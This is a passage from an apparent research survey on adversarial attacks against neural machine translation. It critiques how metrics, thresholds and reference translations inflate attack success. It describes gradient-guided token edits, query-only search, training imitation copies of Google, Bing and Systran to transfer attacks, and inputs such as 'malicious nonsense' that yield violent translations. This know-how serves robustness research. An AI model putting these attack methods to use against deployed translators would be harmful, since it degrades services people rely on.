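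| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Both attacks pass clearly with the scores that count matching words or characters, but neither passes with BERTScore, which compares embeddings. The new translations may use different words for much the same meaning, or BERTScore may be too insensitive to detect the damage. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' tests on the English-to-French Marian model, BERTScore gave TransFool's altered inputs 0.95 and Seq2Sick's 0.94, even though Seq2Sick damaged the sentences far more. The results don't show which explanation is right, so they only weakly support Burnyshev and colleagues' conclusion that translation models are robust.

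### Separating the effects of the edit from the model's errors

Sadrizadeh and colleagues divide the changes in a translation into those that follow directly from the edit, such as "le Québec", and those caused by a model failure, such as the missing phrase about eagerness. To test for failures, they translated sentences into French with the attacked Marian model and back into English with another model. If the French translation is good, the back-translation should match the input sentence, whether that sentence names Oregon or Quebec. They measured the match with BLEURT-20.

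| Sentences compared | Average BLEURT-20 score |
|---|---|
| Original English and its back-translation | 0.81 |
| Altered English and its back-translation | 0.73 |
| Original and altered English | 0.66 |
| French translations of the two | 0.49 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.73 answers the objection well, because the test compares each altered sentence with its own back-translation, so a changed name or number doesn't lower the score if the back-translation preserves it. However, the drop is only about 10%, while the same attack lowered BLEU against the old reference by 57%. The two scores have different scales, but the contrast suggests that scoring against the old reference overstates the damage.

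Back-translation can also make a translation look worse or better than it is. No translator can render TransFool's "with your husband said" with confidence. Even if the French was a reasonable guess, the return translation would probably be more grammatical than the input and so match it poorly. But if the model copies a nonsense word such as "Interesserrage" into the French and the second model copies it back, the match is perfect. A control group of sentences with equally unnatural random edits would show how much of the drop is due to the choice of edits.

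The comparison between 0.66 and 0.49 is weaker evidence. It is close to Michel and colleagues' criterion, with BLEURT-20 in place of chrF. If identical sentences score 1, the sum is 0.66 + 0.51 = 1.17. But BLEURT-20 scores may not be comparable between English and French. Correct translations can also differ in wording, so although the gap shows that the outputs changed more than the inputs, it doesn't show that the new outputs are wrong.

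Sadrizadeh and colleagues also asked people to compare French translations of the altered sentences with human reference translations. For all three attacks they tested, similarity was lower in French than in English, and the difference was largest for TransFool. However, the altered English sentences were compared with the originals, while the French translations were compared with a human's. Marian's translation of an unaltered sentence would also differ from the human translation, so the attack did not cause all of the gap.

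In another survey, raters saw the altered English sentence and judged whether a French sentence was a good translation of it. For successful attacks, they gave the human reference translation of the original sentence a higher score than Marian's translation of the altered one, even though the reference may contain the wrong name or number. But the survey didn't include Marian's translations of the original sentences, which might also have scored below the references. It therefore shows that the new translations were poor, not that the attack made them worse. The correlation between the raters' scores for the references was also only 0.40.

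Zogaj and colleagues included the missing baseline in their 2026 study of rewritten sentences. Ten native German speakers saw each English sentence with its NLLB translation and rated, from 1 to 100, how accurately the German reflected the English. They also rated the English sentence itself.

| English text | Translation quality | Grammaticality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
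| Rewritten by the untrained model | 57.6 | 74.8 | 64.4 |
| Rewritten by the trained model | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.0 |

An outdated reference can't explain this 15-point drop, because the raters judged each translation against the text the model had received. Less fluent English probably isn't the main reason either. Among the trained model's rewrites, translation quality didn't correlate significantly with grammaticality or naturalness, although there were only 50 source texts.

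The design would suit attacks that change a few tokens, but these rewrites change whole sentences. One turned a remark about selling "poshness to the little people" into "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". A system that translates the rewrite badly has a weakness with slang. The usual claim for a few-token attack is instead that a model translates one sentence well and a nearly identical one badly.

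### Averages, proxies and thresholds

Averages over all inputs make attacks that often fail look better than they are, as the Marian results in the previous section showed. On mBART50, this changes which attack looks best. The table gives Sadrizadeh and colleagues' results for English-to-French translation under the half-BLEU rule.

| Attack | Success rate | Source similarity, all inputs | Source similarity, successes | Fall in BLEU, all inputs | Fall in BLEU, successes |
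|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 60.7% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 53% | 66% |
| kNN | 30.8% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 29% | 72% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 25.5% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 19% | 74% |

Across all inputs, kNN preserves the source best and TransFool does the most damage, but among successful attacks, TransFool preserves the source best and Seq2Sick does the most damage. For kNN to average 0.85 overall, its failed attempts must have averaged about 0.89.

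Averages over successful attacks are hard to interpret. An attack counts as successful if it causes a large fall in BLEU, even if it changed the source so much that any translator's score would have fallen. Seq2Sick's source similarity is 0.53, so many of its successes are probably of this kind. Each attack also succeeds on a different set of sentences.

A better measure counts an attack as successful only if it both damages the output and keeps the source similarity above a minimum. Sadrizadeh and colleagues applied this measure with a range of minimums. Success rates fell as the minimum rose, but TransFool stayed ahead of the other two attacks. It also stayed ahead when they limited the number of new grammatical errors. These results support the ranking of the attacks, within the limits of the sentence encoder discussed earlier.

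The sentiment test that Cheng and colleagues used, in which only 2.2% of labels changed, also needs a baseline. They don't report how many of the original sentences had each label. If 99% of the sentences were neutral, two unrelated sentences would have the same label about 98% of the time, which is no worse than Seq2Sick's 97.8%. Comparing each original's label with that of a randomly chosen altered sentence would provide the baseline.

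Success thresholds also differ between papers, and two reasonable ones can disagree about the same attack. Suppose a paper uses the same score for inputs and outputs. One rule requires the output score to fall by more than half, and another requires the source similarity plus the fractional drop in output score to exceed 1. An attack with a source similarity of 0.40 that lowers the output score by 55% passes the first rule but fails the second, because its sum is 0.95. An attack with a source similarity of 0.90 that lowers the output score by 20% fails the first rule but passes the second, with a sum of 1.10. The first attack changes the source so much that its success is weak evidence of a fault in the model, while the second may reveal a small but real fault.

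### Learned metrics and outdated references

Learned metrics such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX usually take the source as input along with the translation and the reference, so in principle they could score "Québec" as correct for the altered sentence even though the old reference contains "Oregon".

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested how much these metrics rely on the source and the reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced one or the other with an unrelated sentence. COMET's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference, so the reference had about ten times as much influence as the source. The ratio was 1.5 for xCOMET and 1.3 for MetricX. For translation out of English, the two had roughly equal influence on MetricX.

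Giving COMET the altered sentence therefore does little to correct for an outdated reference. But the test replaced whole sentences, and a reference with one wrong name would distort a metric's score much less.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested whether translation metrics detect wrong names. It used GPT-5.5 to replace names in the reference translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, and left the translations being scored unchanged. A good metric should score a translation higher against the correct reference, but XCOMET gave a higher score against the wrong one in 27% of cases, and MetricX in 23%. These rates rose to 38% and 30% in the group with the fewest swapped names, which most closely matches an attack that changes one name.

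The chrF results cast doubt on these figures. The chrF score rose in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Swapping one name for another shouldn't make a reference share that many more characters with an unchanged translation. The altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways, perhaps by following the translation's wording more closely. Such differences would also inflate the error rates for xCOMET and MetricX.

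Kim and colleagues' test with natural errors doesn't have this problem. They scored 288 human translations into German with no marked errors against a second human reference. The average chrF score was 59.9 when that reference was also free of errors and 52.2 when it contained an error. Part of this difference may come from harder sentences, since a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave the second group lower scores. The correlation between chrF and human judgment fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when the reference contained an error, while MetricX's correlation hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. The test covers only one language pair, but it suggests that chrF, the score in Michel and colleagues' criterion, is a poor choice when the reference no longer fits the source.

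Metrics that use no reference avoid the problem of an outdated one, but a learned metric can overlook severe failures. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that xCOMET gave average scores of 74 out of 100 to empty translations and 82 to untranslated copies of the source. An attack that makes a model output nothing could therefore look almost harmless. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) finds that, in Indian languages, COMET scores rightly change little when a text is paraphrased but are less reliable when its meaning changes. Evaluators who use these metrics on attacks would need to check separately for empty, copied and shortened outputs.

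### Training on altered sentences

Adversarial training offers a different way to test whether edits preserve meaning. It teaches a model to give the original translation $y$ for an altered source $\hat x$. Michel and colleagues combine the usual training loss with a loss on the altered sentence:

$$L'=(1-\alpha)\,L(x,y)+\alpha\,L(\hat x,y)$$

When a model is trained on an edited input paired with the original translation $y$, it learns to ignore the edit if the meaning is preserved, since $y$ is still correct. But if the edit changes "Oregon" to "Quebec", the model learns to translate "Quebec" as "l'Oregon". Training on edits that change the meaning should therefore make the model worse on ordinary text.

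Michel and colleagues trained word-based LSTMs on character swaps or unrestricted replacements, with three changes per sentence. With $\alpha=1$, the training data contained only altered sentences. The table shows their results averaged over Czech, German and French.

| Training | chrF on ordinary text | Fall in chrF under character swaps |
|---|---|---|
| No altered sentences | 49.7 | 24.2% |
| Unrestricted replacements, $\alpha=1$ | 47.0 | 26.0% |
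| Unrestricted replacements, $\alpha=0.5$ | 49.3 | 26.2% |
| Character swaps, $\alpha=1$ | 49.4 | 16.5% |
| Character swaps, $\alpha=0.5$ | 49.9 | 18.9% |

The results for ordinary text fit the prediction. Training only on unrestricted replacements lowered the score by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for training only on character swaps. Including the original sentences in training prevented most of the drop from unrestricted replacements, but those models still didn't become more robust.

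The gain in robustness is harder to interpret, because Michel and colleagues report results only against character swaps, the same kind of edit that some of the models were trained on. Preserved meaning may also not be the reason for the gain. A word-based model treats every misspelled word as unknown, so training on misspellings may mainly improve how it handles a missing word. Training on close synonyms and testing on a different kind of edit would test the criterion better.

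Some newer work does test models on unfamiliar edits. *destroR* trained Bangla text models on different kinds of rewriting, then attacked them by translating texts into another language and back. This attack still succeeded 20.9% of the time against models trained on it and 22.9% against models trained on paraphrases, so training on the same attack gave only a small advantage. The study used one random seed, and no human annotators have yet checked whether the rewrites keep the original meaning.

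In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) attack speech translation models by changing the forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives, as a language learner might in saying "you bring us happy". Creating altered speech for training takes a lot of resources, so they first train a model to represent spoken and written words similarly. They then replace a spoken word's representation with that of its altered written form and keep the original translation as the target.

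Training on small edits improved translation of altered speech by an average of more than 3 BLEU points across four language pairs. The models also did better on ordinary speech than models trained on synthetic altered recordings. This suggests, as Michel and colleagues found, that training on small edits can improve robustness without making performance on ordinary input much worse. People in an earlier study judged that this type of edit preserves meaning, but a new verb ending can change the tense, and a new noun ending can turn a singular into a plural. In those cases the original translation is no longer correct, and a model trained on it can wrongly learn to ignore the ending.

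## Transfer and attacks without access to the model

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's gradients, but commercial translators such as Google Translate and Baidu show users only the translations. An attacker can still find damaging inputs for such a model in four main ways.

| Method | Procedure | What the attacked model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Pure transfer | Build an altered sentence against a reference model, then submit it unchanged | Nothing before the final test |
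| Query-guided transfer | Use a reference model's gradients to propose changes and the attacked model's translations to decide when to stop | Tens of translations per sentence |
| Query-only search | Try many replacements and keep the ones that damage the attacked model's translations most | Often over a thousand translations per sentence |
| Imitation | Train a copy on the attacked model's translations of ordinary sentences, attack the copy with gradients, then submit the results | Up to millions of translations in advance, then one per altered sentence |

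Success rates for these methods aren't directly comparable, because each query gives the attacker another chance. If 27 attempts each had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 70% of the time. A rate of 70% after 27 queries therefore doesn't mean that most sentences built against one model also work on another.

### TransFool with a few queries

In their black-box version of TransFool, Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked mBART50 using gradients from a reference model, Marian. mBART50 translates each new sentence the search produces, and the search stops when the translation's BLEU score is low enough. This is query-guided transfer, because mBART50's translations help determine the final sentence.

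The table gives success rates under the half-BLEU rule, with the average number of queries in parentheses. The last column is for word-saliency search, a query-only attack.

| Translation from English | TransFool, Marian's gradients | TransFool, mBART50's own gradients | Word-saliency search |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.19% (27) | 60.68% | 56.21% (1,423) |
| German | 66.76% (23) | 62.87% | 44.33% (1,262) |
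| Chinese | 63.27% (36) | 57.50% | 40.00% (1,782) |

TransFool succeeded more often with Marian's gradients than with those of mBART50, the model it was attacking, partly because it changed more of the input. For French, it modified 17.1% of tokens with Marian's gradients, and the altered sentences had an average perplexity of 175. With mBART50's gradients, the figures were 10.6% and 121. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also tuned the attack's settings on Marian, so the settings may suit Marian's embeddings better.

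The TransFool paper doesn't report how often the attack works by pure transfer, using only Marian to determine when to stop. The results therefore show that an attacker with Marian and a few dozen queries to mBART50 can damage mBART50's translations, but they don't show how many weaknesses the two models share.

The attack also works when the two models translate into different languages. With an English-to-German Marian model as the reference, TransFool succeeded on 60.5% of sentences against Marian's English-to-French model and 61.7% against mBART50. With French and German swapped, the rates were 66.2% and 63.9%. Each attack took 23 or 24 queries on average. These tests used different sentences from the ones in the table, so they don't measure how much the success rate drops when the target languages differ.

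TransFool succeeded against Google Translate on 67.8% of sentences for English to French, and on 67.4% when the reference model translated into French and Google into German. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't say how many queries they sent to Google, so it isn't clear how much Google's own translations guided the search. They conclude that TransFool finds failures common to many translators. But an edit that makes the reference translation outdated would lower the BLEU score for any translator and any output language.

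### Searching with queries alone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced word-saliency search, which needs no gradients. It measures damage by round-trip translation. Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ the altered one, and $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$ the results of translating each into the other language and back. The attacker looks for the replacements that maximize

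$$E(x,x')=\text{BLEU}(x,\hat x)-\text{BLEU}(x',\hat x')$$

This avoids the problem of an outdated reference, because it compares each sentence with its own back-translation. The search has three stages:

1. For each word, find the 10 closest words in the embedding space of a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. Leave out words that don't fit the sentence's grammar.
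2. Test every candidate at every position and make the replacement that increases $E$ most. Repeat until the sentence has 20% new words.
3. Try to improve the result by restoring one replaced word and replacing a different one. Continue until a full round of such exchanges brings no improvement.

Word saliency makes the third stage faster. A word's saliency is 1 minus the probability that the masked language model assigns to it when it is hidden. If the model assigns "witch" a probability of 0.01 in "The green ___ arrived", its saliency is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues expect high-saliency words to be easier to attack because many other words could fill the gap, so some exchanges consider only the five most salient positions. In one test, this cut the time per sentence from 25.5 to 8.2 minutes, while the average loss in round-trip BLEU fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%.

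The second stage alone requires many queries. Replacing four words in a 20-word sentence takes 740 translations: 200 for the first replacement, 190 for the second, 180 for the third and 170 for the fourth.

On a Chinese-to-English Transformer, the full search lowered round-trip BLEU by an average of 95.6%. Choosing positions at random but using the most damaging candidate at each lowered it by 70.8%. Replacing a fifth of the words, with both positions and candidates chosen at random, lowered it by 48.6%, about half as much as the full search.

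The results of Sadrizadeh and colleagues' comparison of word-saliency search with TransFool depend partly on their success rule. TransFool stops when BLEU against the human reference is low enough, which is almost the same as the success rule, while word-saliency search is designed to lower round-trip BLEU. For French, both attacks reduced BLEU against the reference by an average of 58%, even though TransFool passed the threshold more often. Changing the back-translation model also raised word-saliency search's success rate on German translations from 44.3% to 51.7%. TransFool is still clearly faster and changes fewer tokens. For French, it took 43 seconds and changed 17% of tokens, while word-saliency search took 32 minutes and changed 31%.

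### Shared weaknesses or damaged sentences

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested pure transfer for two other attacks, kNN and the adapted Seq2Sick. They altered sentences to attack Marian, then gave the same sentences to mBART50. The table compares the results with those of attacks built directly against mBART50.

| Attack and output language | Built and tested on Marian | Built on Marian, tested on mBART50 | Built and tested on mBART50 |
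|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, French | 36.5% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| kNN, German | 39.2% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| kNN, Chinese | 31.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Seq2Sick, French | 27.0% | 26.0% | 25.5% |
| Seq2Sick, German | 35.6% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| Seq2Sick, Chinese | 28.8% | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The attacks lost at most about five percentage points when transferred to mBART50. In most cases, building them with mBART50's own gradients would have helped little or not at all, which suggests that they do not exploit weaknesses specific to one model.

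Marian and mBART50 might share the same weaknesses, but the altered English may also be so damaged that any translation of it would differ from the old reference. Seq2Sick turned the sentence about Oregon's drivers into nonsense that begins "The most buzz is FREE" and ends with "the country's great developer". Even an excellent translation of this would score badly against a French reference about Oregon. For French, Seq2Sick's successful inputs averaged only about 0.55 in similarity to the originals on both models.

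The damage explanation therefore probably accounts for most of Seq2Sick's transfer and much of kNN's. It is less convincing for TransFool, whose inputs stay closer to the originals. TransFool also made Marian's back-translations somewhat worse, which an outdated reference translation can't explain. However, Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran that test only on the model that supplied the gradients.

Results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that much of the damage carries over to other systems. They altered Chinese sentences to attack their own models, then submitted them without further changes to Baidu and Bing. The table gives results for the sentences built to attack the Transformer.

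| Input | Loss in round-trip BLEU on the Transformer | Round-trip BLEU on Baidu | Round-trip BLEU on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | none | 41.8 | 38.2 |
| Random positions, most damaging candidates | 48.1 points | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Full word-saliency search | 66.0 points | 17.3 | 14.7 |

On the Transformer, the full search did 18 points more damage than the version with random positions, but on Baidu and Bing it did only about 2.4 points more. Most of the benefit of choosing positions carefully was therefore specific to the Transformer, while the effect of replacing a fifth of the words, whatever their positions, transferred well.

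The large falls on Baidu and Bing may also be exaggerated. To translate the English back into Chinese, Zhang and colleagues used a model they had trained further on the NIST test sets, the source of the sentences they attacked. It scored 83 BLEU on these sets, compared with 56 for their German-to-English model on its own test set. If it had partly memorized the original Chinese sentences, it would reconstruct them more accurately than altered ones, even if Baidu and Bing translated both equally well.

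Still, some real errors transfer. In one Chinese sentence, the search changed "conference" in "the chairperson of the conference" to a word that Zhang and colleagues translate as "convention". The recurrent model they used to build the attack translated the phrase as the chairman of the "npc standing committee". Baidu translated it as "the president of the National People's Congress", China's legislature. Both systems appear to have inserted a well-known institution that the sentence doesn't name.

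Zhang and colleagues also cite a user's October 2020 report that Google gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". An attack that searches only for changes in the output would miss this error, because the output stayed the same when it should have changed.

### Training a copy of the attacked model

An imitation model is trained to reproduce the attacked model's outputs. Wallace and colleagues collected Google, Bing and Systran translations for about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a large Transformer on each set. They needed only the translations, not the probabilities, and estimate that the data could cost as little as $10. They then ran their gradient-guided attacks on the imitation models and submitted the successful inputs to the real systems.

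| System | System's BLEU score | Copy's BLEU score | BLEU between their outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 |

The copies nearly matched the originals on German news. In a separate German-to-English test, two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points had a BLEU score of 62.1 between their outputs. This suggests that the copies are about as similar to the commercial systems as two closely related models are to each other, although that test used different languages and texts.

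An attacker doesn't need to know the system's architecture or training data. In another controlled test, Wallace and colleagues trained a convolutional network to imitate a Transformer, using proceedings of the European Parliament instead of the talks the Transformer was trained on. With three times as much data, the copy scored 33.8 BLEU, and the original scored 34.6.

Wallace and colleagues' antonym attack tests transfer more strictly than a fall in BLEU does, because it succeeds only if the output contains one particular wrong word. The last column is the success rate on the copy multiplied by the share of those successes that transferred.

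| System | Success on the copy | Share that transferred | Success on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

More than three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded on the copy failed on the real system, even though the two were very similar. kNN and Seq2Sick kept most of their success on mBART50, which wasn't trained to resemble Marian. The difference supports the view that much of the earlier transfer came from damaged sentences and a loose success rule. The antonym attacks that did transfer are better evidence of shared weaknesses, since damaging a sentence doesn't usually make a translator output the antonym of a particular word.

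Wallace and colleagues also built "malicious nonsense" by replacing as many tokens as possible in a sentence such as "I will kill you" without changing its translation. Google translated one of these inputs, "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land", into a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country". Between 11% and 17.5% of these inputs transferred from the copies to the real systems.

Attacks transfer more often from an imitation model than from an ordinary one. When Wallace and colleagues attacked an ordinary Transformer trained on public data, 8.8% of the successful inputs transferred to Google. They describe this as about half the rate for the imitation model. They don't name the attack they used for this test, but their description fits the 17.5% rate for malicious nonsense better than the 22% rate for the antonym attack.

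Their clearest evidence of a transferred weakness is a phrase that works on almost any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to English inputs made Systran's translations almost unrelated to its original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between them. Adding seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two tests, so the damage came from the choice of word rather than from adding unfamiliar tokens. The score didn't penalize extra output, so translating the added words would not by itself have lowered it much.

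These tests date from April 2020, and the commercial systems have changed since. In the 2024 paper on NMT-Obfuscator, Sadrizadeh and colleagues give an example in which inserting the word "this" makes DeepL skip a sentence, but one example doesn't show how often the attack works.

### A defense against imitation

A translation service can make copying harder by sometimes returning a different translation that is still good but less useful for training. Wallace and colleagues' defense works in four steps:

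1. Generate the normal translation and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard alternatives whose BLEU score against the normal translation is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. For each remaining alternative, calculate the gradient that an imitation model would follow if it trained on that translation. Since the service can't see the attacker's model, it uses ten saved versions of its own Transformer as stand-ins.
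4. Return the alternative whose gradient points furthest from that of the normal translation, unless the difference is small.

In one setting, this defense lowered the imitation model's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7, about twice as much as it lowered the service's own score, which fell from 34.6 to 33.8. It also reduced the transfer rate of malicious nonsense from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on the threshold.

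This kind of defense can't be expected to reduce transfer to zero. When Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on separate halves of the same dataset, 11.5% of attacks transferred between them. If 11.5% is the minimum, the strictest version of the defense removed 11 of the 26.5 percentage points (about 42%) that imitation had added. The service has to generate 100 extra translations and calculate their gradients for each request, which would be expensive at the scale of Google Translate. Wallace and colleagues tested the defense only on their own models.

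### A classifier as the reference model

The reference model can be a small classifier instead of a translator. Wang and colleagues use one in their 2025 attack, which they designed for text classification and extended to translation. They query the attacked model on 50 texts and convert each text and its output into vectors. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into three groups, and the classifier learns to predict a text's group from the text alone.

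For each new text, the attacker finds the least similar group. The attacker removes each word in turn to see which removals most increase the classifier's probability for that group, then replaces those words with synonyms. This stops when the classifier's prediction changes or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94. One version of the attack submits the best result to the attacked model, and another submits the top five.

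Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Google, Ali and Baidu Translate. The table gives the relative fall in BLEU.

| Output language and attack | Google | Ali | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, TransFool | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| French, one query | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| French, five queries | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Chinese, TransFool | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Chinese, one query | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
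| Chinese, five queries | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The 0.64 figure is the total drop in BLEU on Ali, although the abstract presents it as the improvement over earlier attacks. The improvement over TransFool on Ali is 0.07. Another attack, PROTES, reduced BLEU more on Baidu's Chinese translations (by 0.68), but it needed about 46 queries and its inputs were less similar to the originals.

The attack matches or exceeds TransFool with only one query per text, so an attacker can do considerable damage without a translation model. However, the size of the damage is uncertain, because studies disagree on how much TransFool lowers BLEU. On Google's French translations, Wang and colleagues report that TransFool lowered both BLEU and chrF by 21%, whereas Sadrizadeh and colleagues report falls of 55% in BLEU and 23% in chrF. The two tests used different sentences, and Google Translate may have changed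 between them. Wang and colleagues may also have calculated BLEU differently. It usually falls much more than chrF, but they report almost identical falls in the two for every attack and system.

They also don't compare their attack with random synonyms. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the classifier contributes.

### Adversarial Translation Optimization

In their 2026 paper, Kalikman and colleagues use no outputs from the attacked models at all. Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), relies on Sentinel, the learned difficulty score described earlier. They search for a text $t$ that minimizes

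$$D(t)+20\,L_{\text{CoLA}}(t)+50\,L_{\text{cos}}(t)$$

Here $D$ is the Sentinel score, which is lower for texts expected to be harder to translate. $L_{\text{CoLA}}$ is the negative log probability that a grammar classifier assigns to the label "acceptable". $L_{\text{cos}}$ measures how far a candidate is from the average of the other current candidates, which keeps the search from splitting into unrelated groups.

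The search keeps about 50 candidate texts at a time. For each one, it uses the gradient to shortlist 200 token replacements and samples 64 altered versions. It then calculates the objective for all of them and keeps the best, along with a few random ones for variety.

Only one of ATO's two versions, ATO-Direct, is close to the few-token attacks described earlier. It replaces one to three words, drawing replacements from about 10,000 common words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens. It selects whichever candidate from the search has the lowest perplexity under the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

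ATO-TwoPhase can rewrite most of a sentence. Its first phase allows pieces of words and often produces gibberish, such as "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase replaces more tokens to lower perplexity, without regard to translation difficulty. It turned this example into the sentence about Marta at the market quoted earlier.

Kalikman and colleagues altered 200 English texts and had three models translate them into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic. The models were NLLB, a dedicated translator; TranslateGemma, an open translation model with 27 billion parameters; and Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial language model. The table gives average xCOMET scores, calculated without a reference translation, and human ratings from 1 to 5, which cover only NLLB's translations of 25 texts.

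| English text | xCOMET | Grammaticality | Plausibility | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen on request | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-Direct lowered xCOMET no more than asking Qwen to replace two words to make the text harder to translate, and its texts were much less grammatical and plausible. Gradient-guided search therefore had no clear advantage over a short prompt when it could change only a few words. Human raters gave lower scores to the translations of ATO-Direct's texts, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (3.5 ± 0.32 compared with 3.9 ± 0.29).

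ATO-TwoPhase did more damage, and it also affected the two stronger models, Gemini-3-Flash and TranslateGemma. It lowered xCOMET by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. By language, the drop ranged from 0.07 for German to 0.14. However, the human evidence that the translations are worse is weak. The average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.4, again with overlapping intervals, and the raters didn't judge any translations by Gemini-3-Flash or TranslateGemma.

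The automatic measures of fluency also failed to detect much of the damage to the English. ATO-TwoPhase's texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, about the same as the originals (69.3), yet people rated them the least grammatical. The grammar classifier also failed to detect much of the damage, despite its large weight in the objective. If its probability for "acceptable" falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the penalty rises by 0.41, which is more than the average fall in the Sentinel score. The search probably found sentences that the classifier labels acceptable but people consider ungrammatical.

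Damaged English could therefore explain much of the fall in translation quality here too. Kalikman and colleagues provide a useful control in their appendix, where they replace two words in each text with random words. Averaging their published scores over the five languages gives these results:

| English text | NLLB | TranslateGemma | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
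| Two words replaced by Qwen on request | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Two random common words | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Random words lowered xCOMET more than either version of ATO on all three models. On a second metric, MetricX, they did more damage than ATO-TwoPhase on NLLB and TranslateGemma and about the same on Gemini-3-Flash. Making a sentence strange is therefore enough to lower the score, so a low score doesn't show that an attack found a particular weakness. ATO's advantage would have to be that its sentences are more natural than randomly altered ones. That seems likely, but the human raters didn't see the random versions.

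The individual examples are mixed evidence of translation errors. ATO-Direct changed a customer-service message to "it was my cable to assist you today", and NLLB translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram". "Telegram" is a correct meaning of "cable", and the altered sentence makes no sense in English either. In another text, ATO-TwoPhase produced "His girlfriend outside of the video footage laughed as she took the video". NLLB's Spanish translation left out the girlfriend, although it had translated the unaltered sentence correctly. The altered sentence is awkward but easy to understand, so the omission is a clear error by NLLB.

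## Adapting an attack to another goal, task or kind of model

Researchers often run an attack outside its original setting. To test a new attack on translation, they need older attacks to compare it with, and these may target classifiers, insert keywords or require a model that reads whole words. They have to rebuild some parts of the older attacks first, and how they do this affects the published success rates.

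Roth and colleagues divide an attack into four parts: a goal function that determines whether the attack has succeeded, a set of allowed changes, a search method, and constraints on the altered text. They note that many attacks differ in only one of these. Gradient-based attacks also have a loss function, which may not match the goal function.

| Part | Original setting | Problem in the new setting |
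|---|---|---|
| Loss | One class label | A translation needs a term for every output token |
| Success rule | The label changes | A translation can change and still be correct |
| Token unit | Whole words | A keyword may consist of several word pieces |
| Similarity measure | Neighbors in one model's embedding table | Another model's table has different neighbors |
| Search | Gradients from an open model | A commercial translator returns only text |

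Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful when the source similarity plus the relative decrease in the output's score is above 1, and they explain how to adapt this rule. For a keyword attack, the output term should indicate whether the keyword appears, and the source term should indicate whether the keyword's translation is absent from the altered input. An attack that puts "dog" in the input to get "Hund" in the output would then not count as successful.

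The threshold has to change too. A keyword either appears or doesn't, so the output term is 1 for every success, and the sum exceeds 1 whenever the source similarity is above zero. A threshold of 1.8 would require a source similarity of at least 0.8.

### Putting a translator in front of the classifier

ACT, which changes the sentiment or topic of a translation, adapts the classifier attacks TextFooler and BAE by putting a translator in front of the classifier. The search may then find inputs that fool the classifier instead of the translator.

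Sadrizadeh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film review that reads "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Unmodified TextFooler changed it to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". Marian translated this correctly into French, but the classifier mislabeled the translation as positive. ACT changed only "desperate" to "upsetting", and Marian mistranslated the result into French that meant "light and moving, endless".

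ACT therefore stops only when it meets the two conditions described earlier. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also tested each condition separately on SST-2 reviews.

| Stopping rule | Success rate | BLEU between old and new translations | Source similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label changes | 28.1% | 58 | 0.89 |
| The wrong class leads by more than 2 logits | 37.7% | 52 | 0.87 |
| BLEU between the translations is below 40 | 36.2% | 32 | 0.85 |
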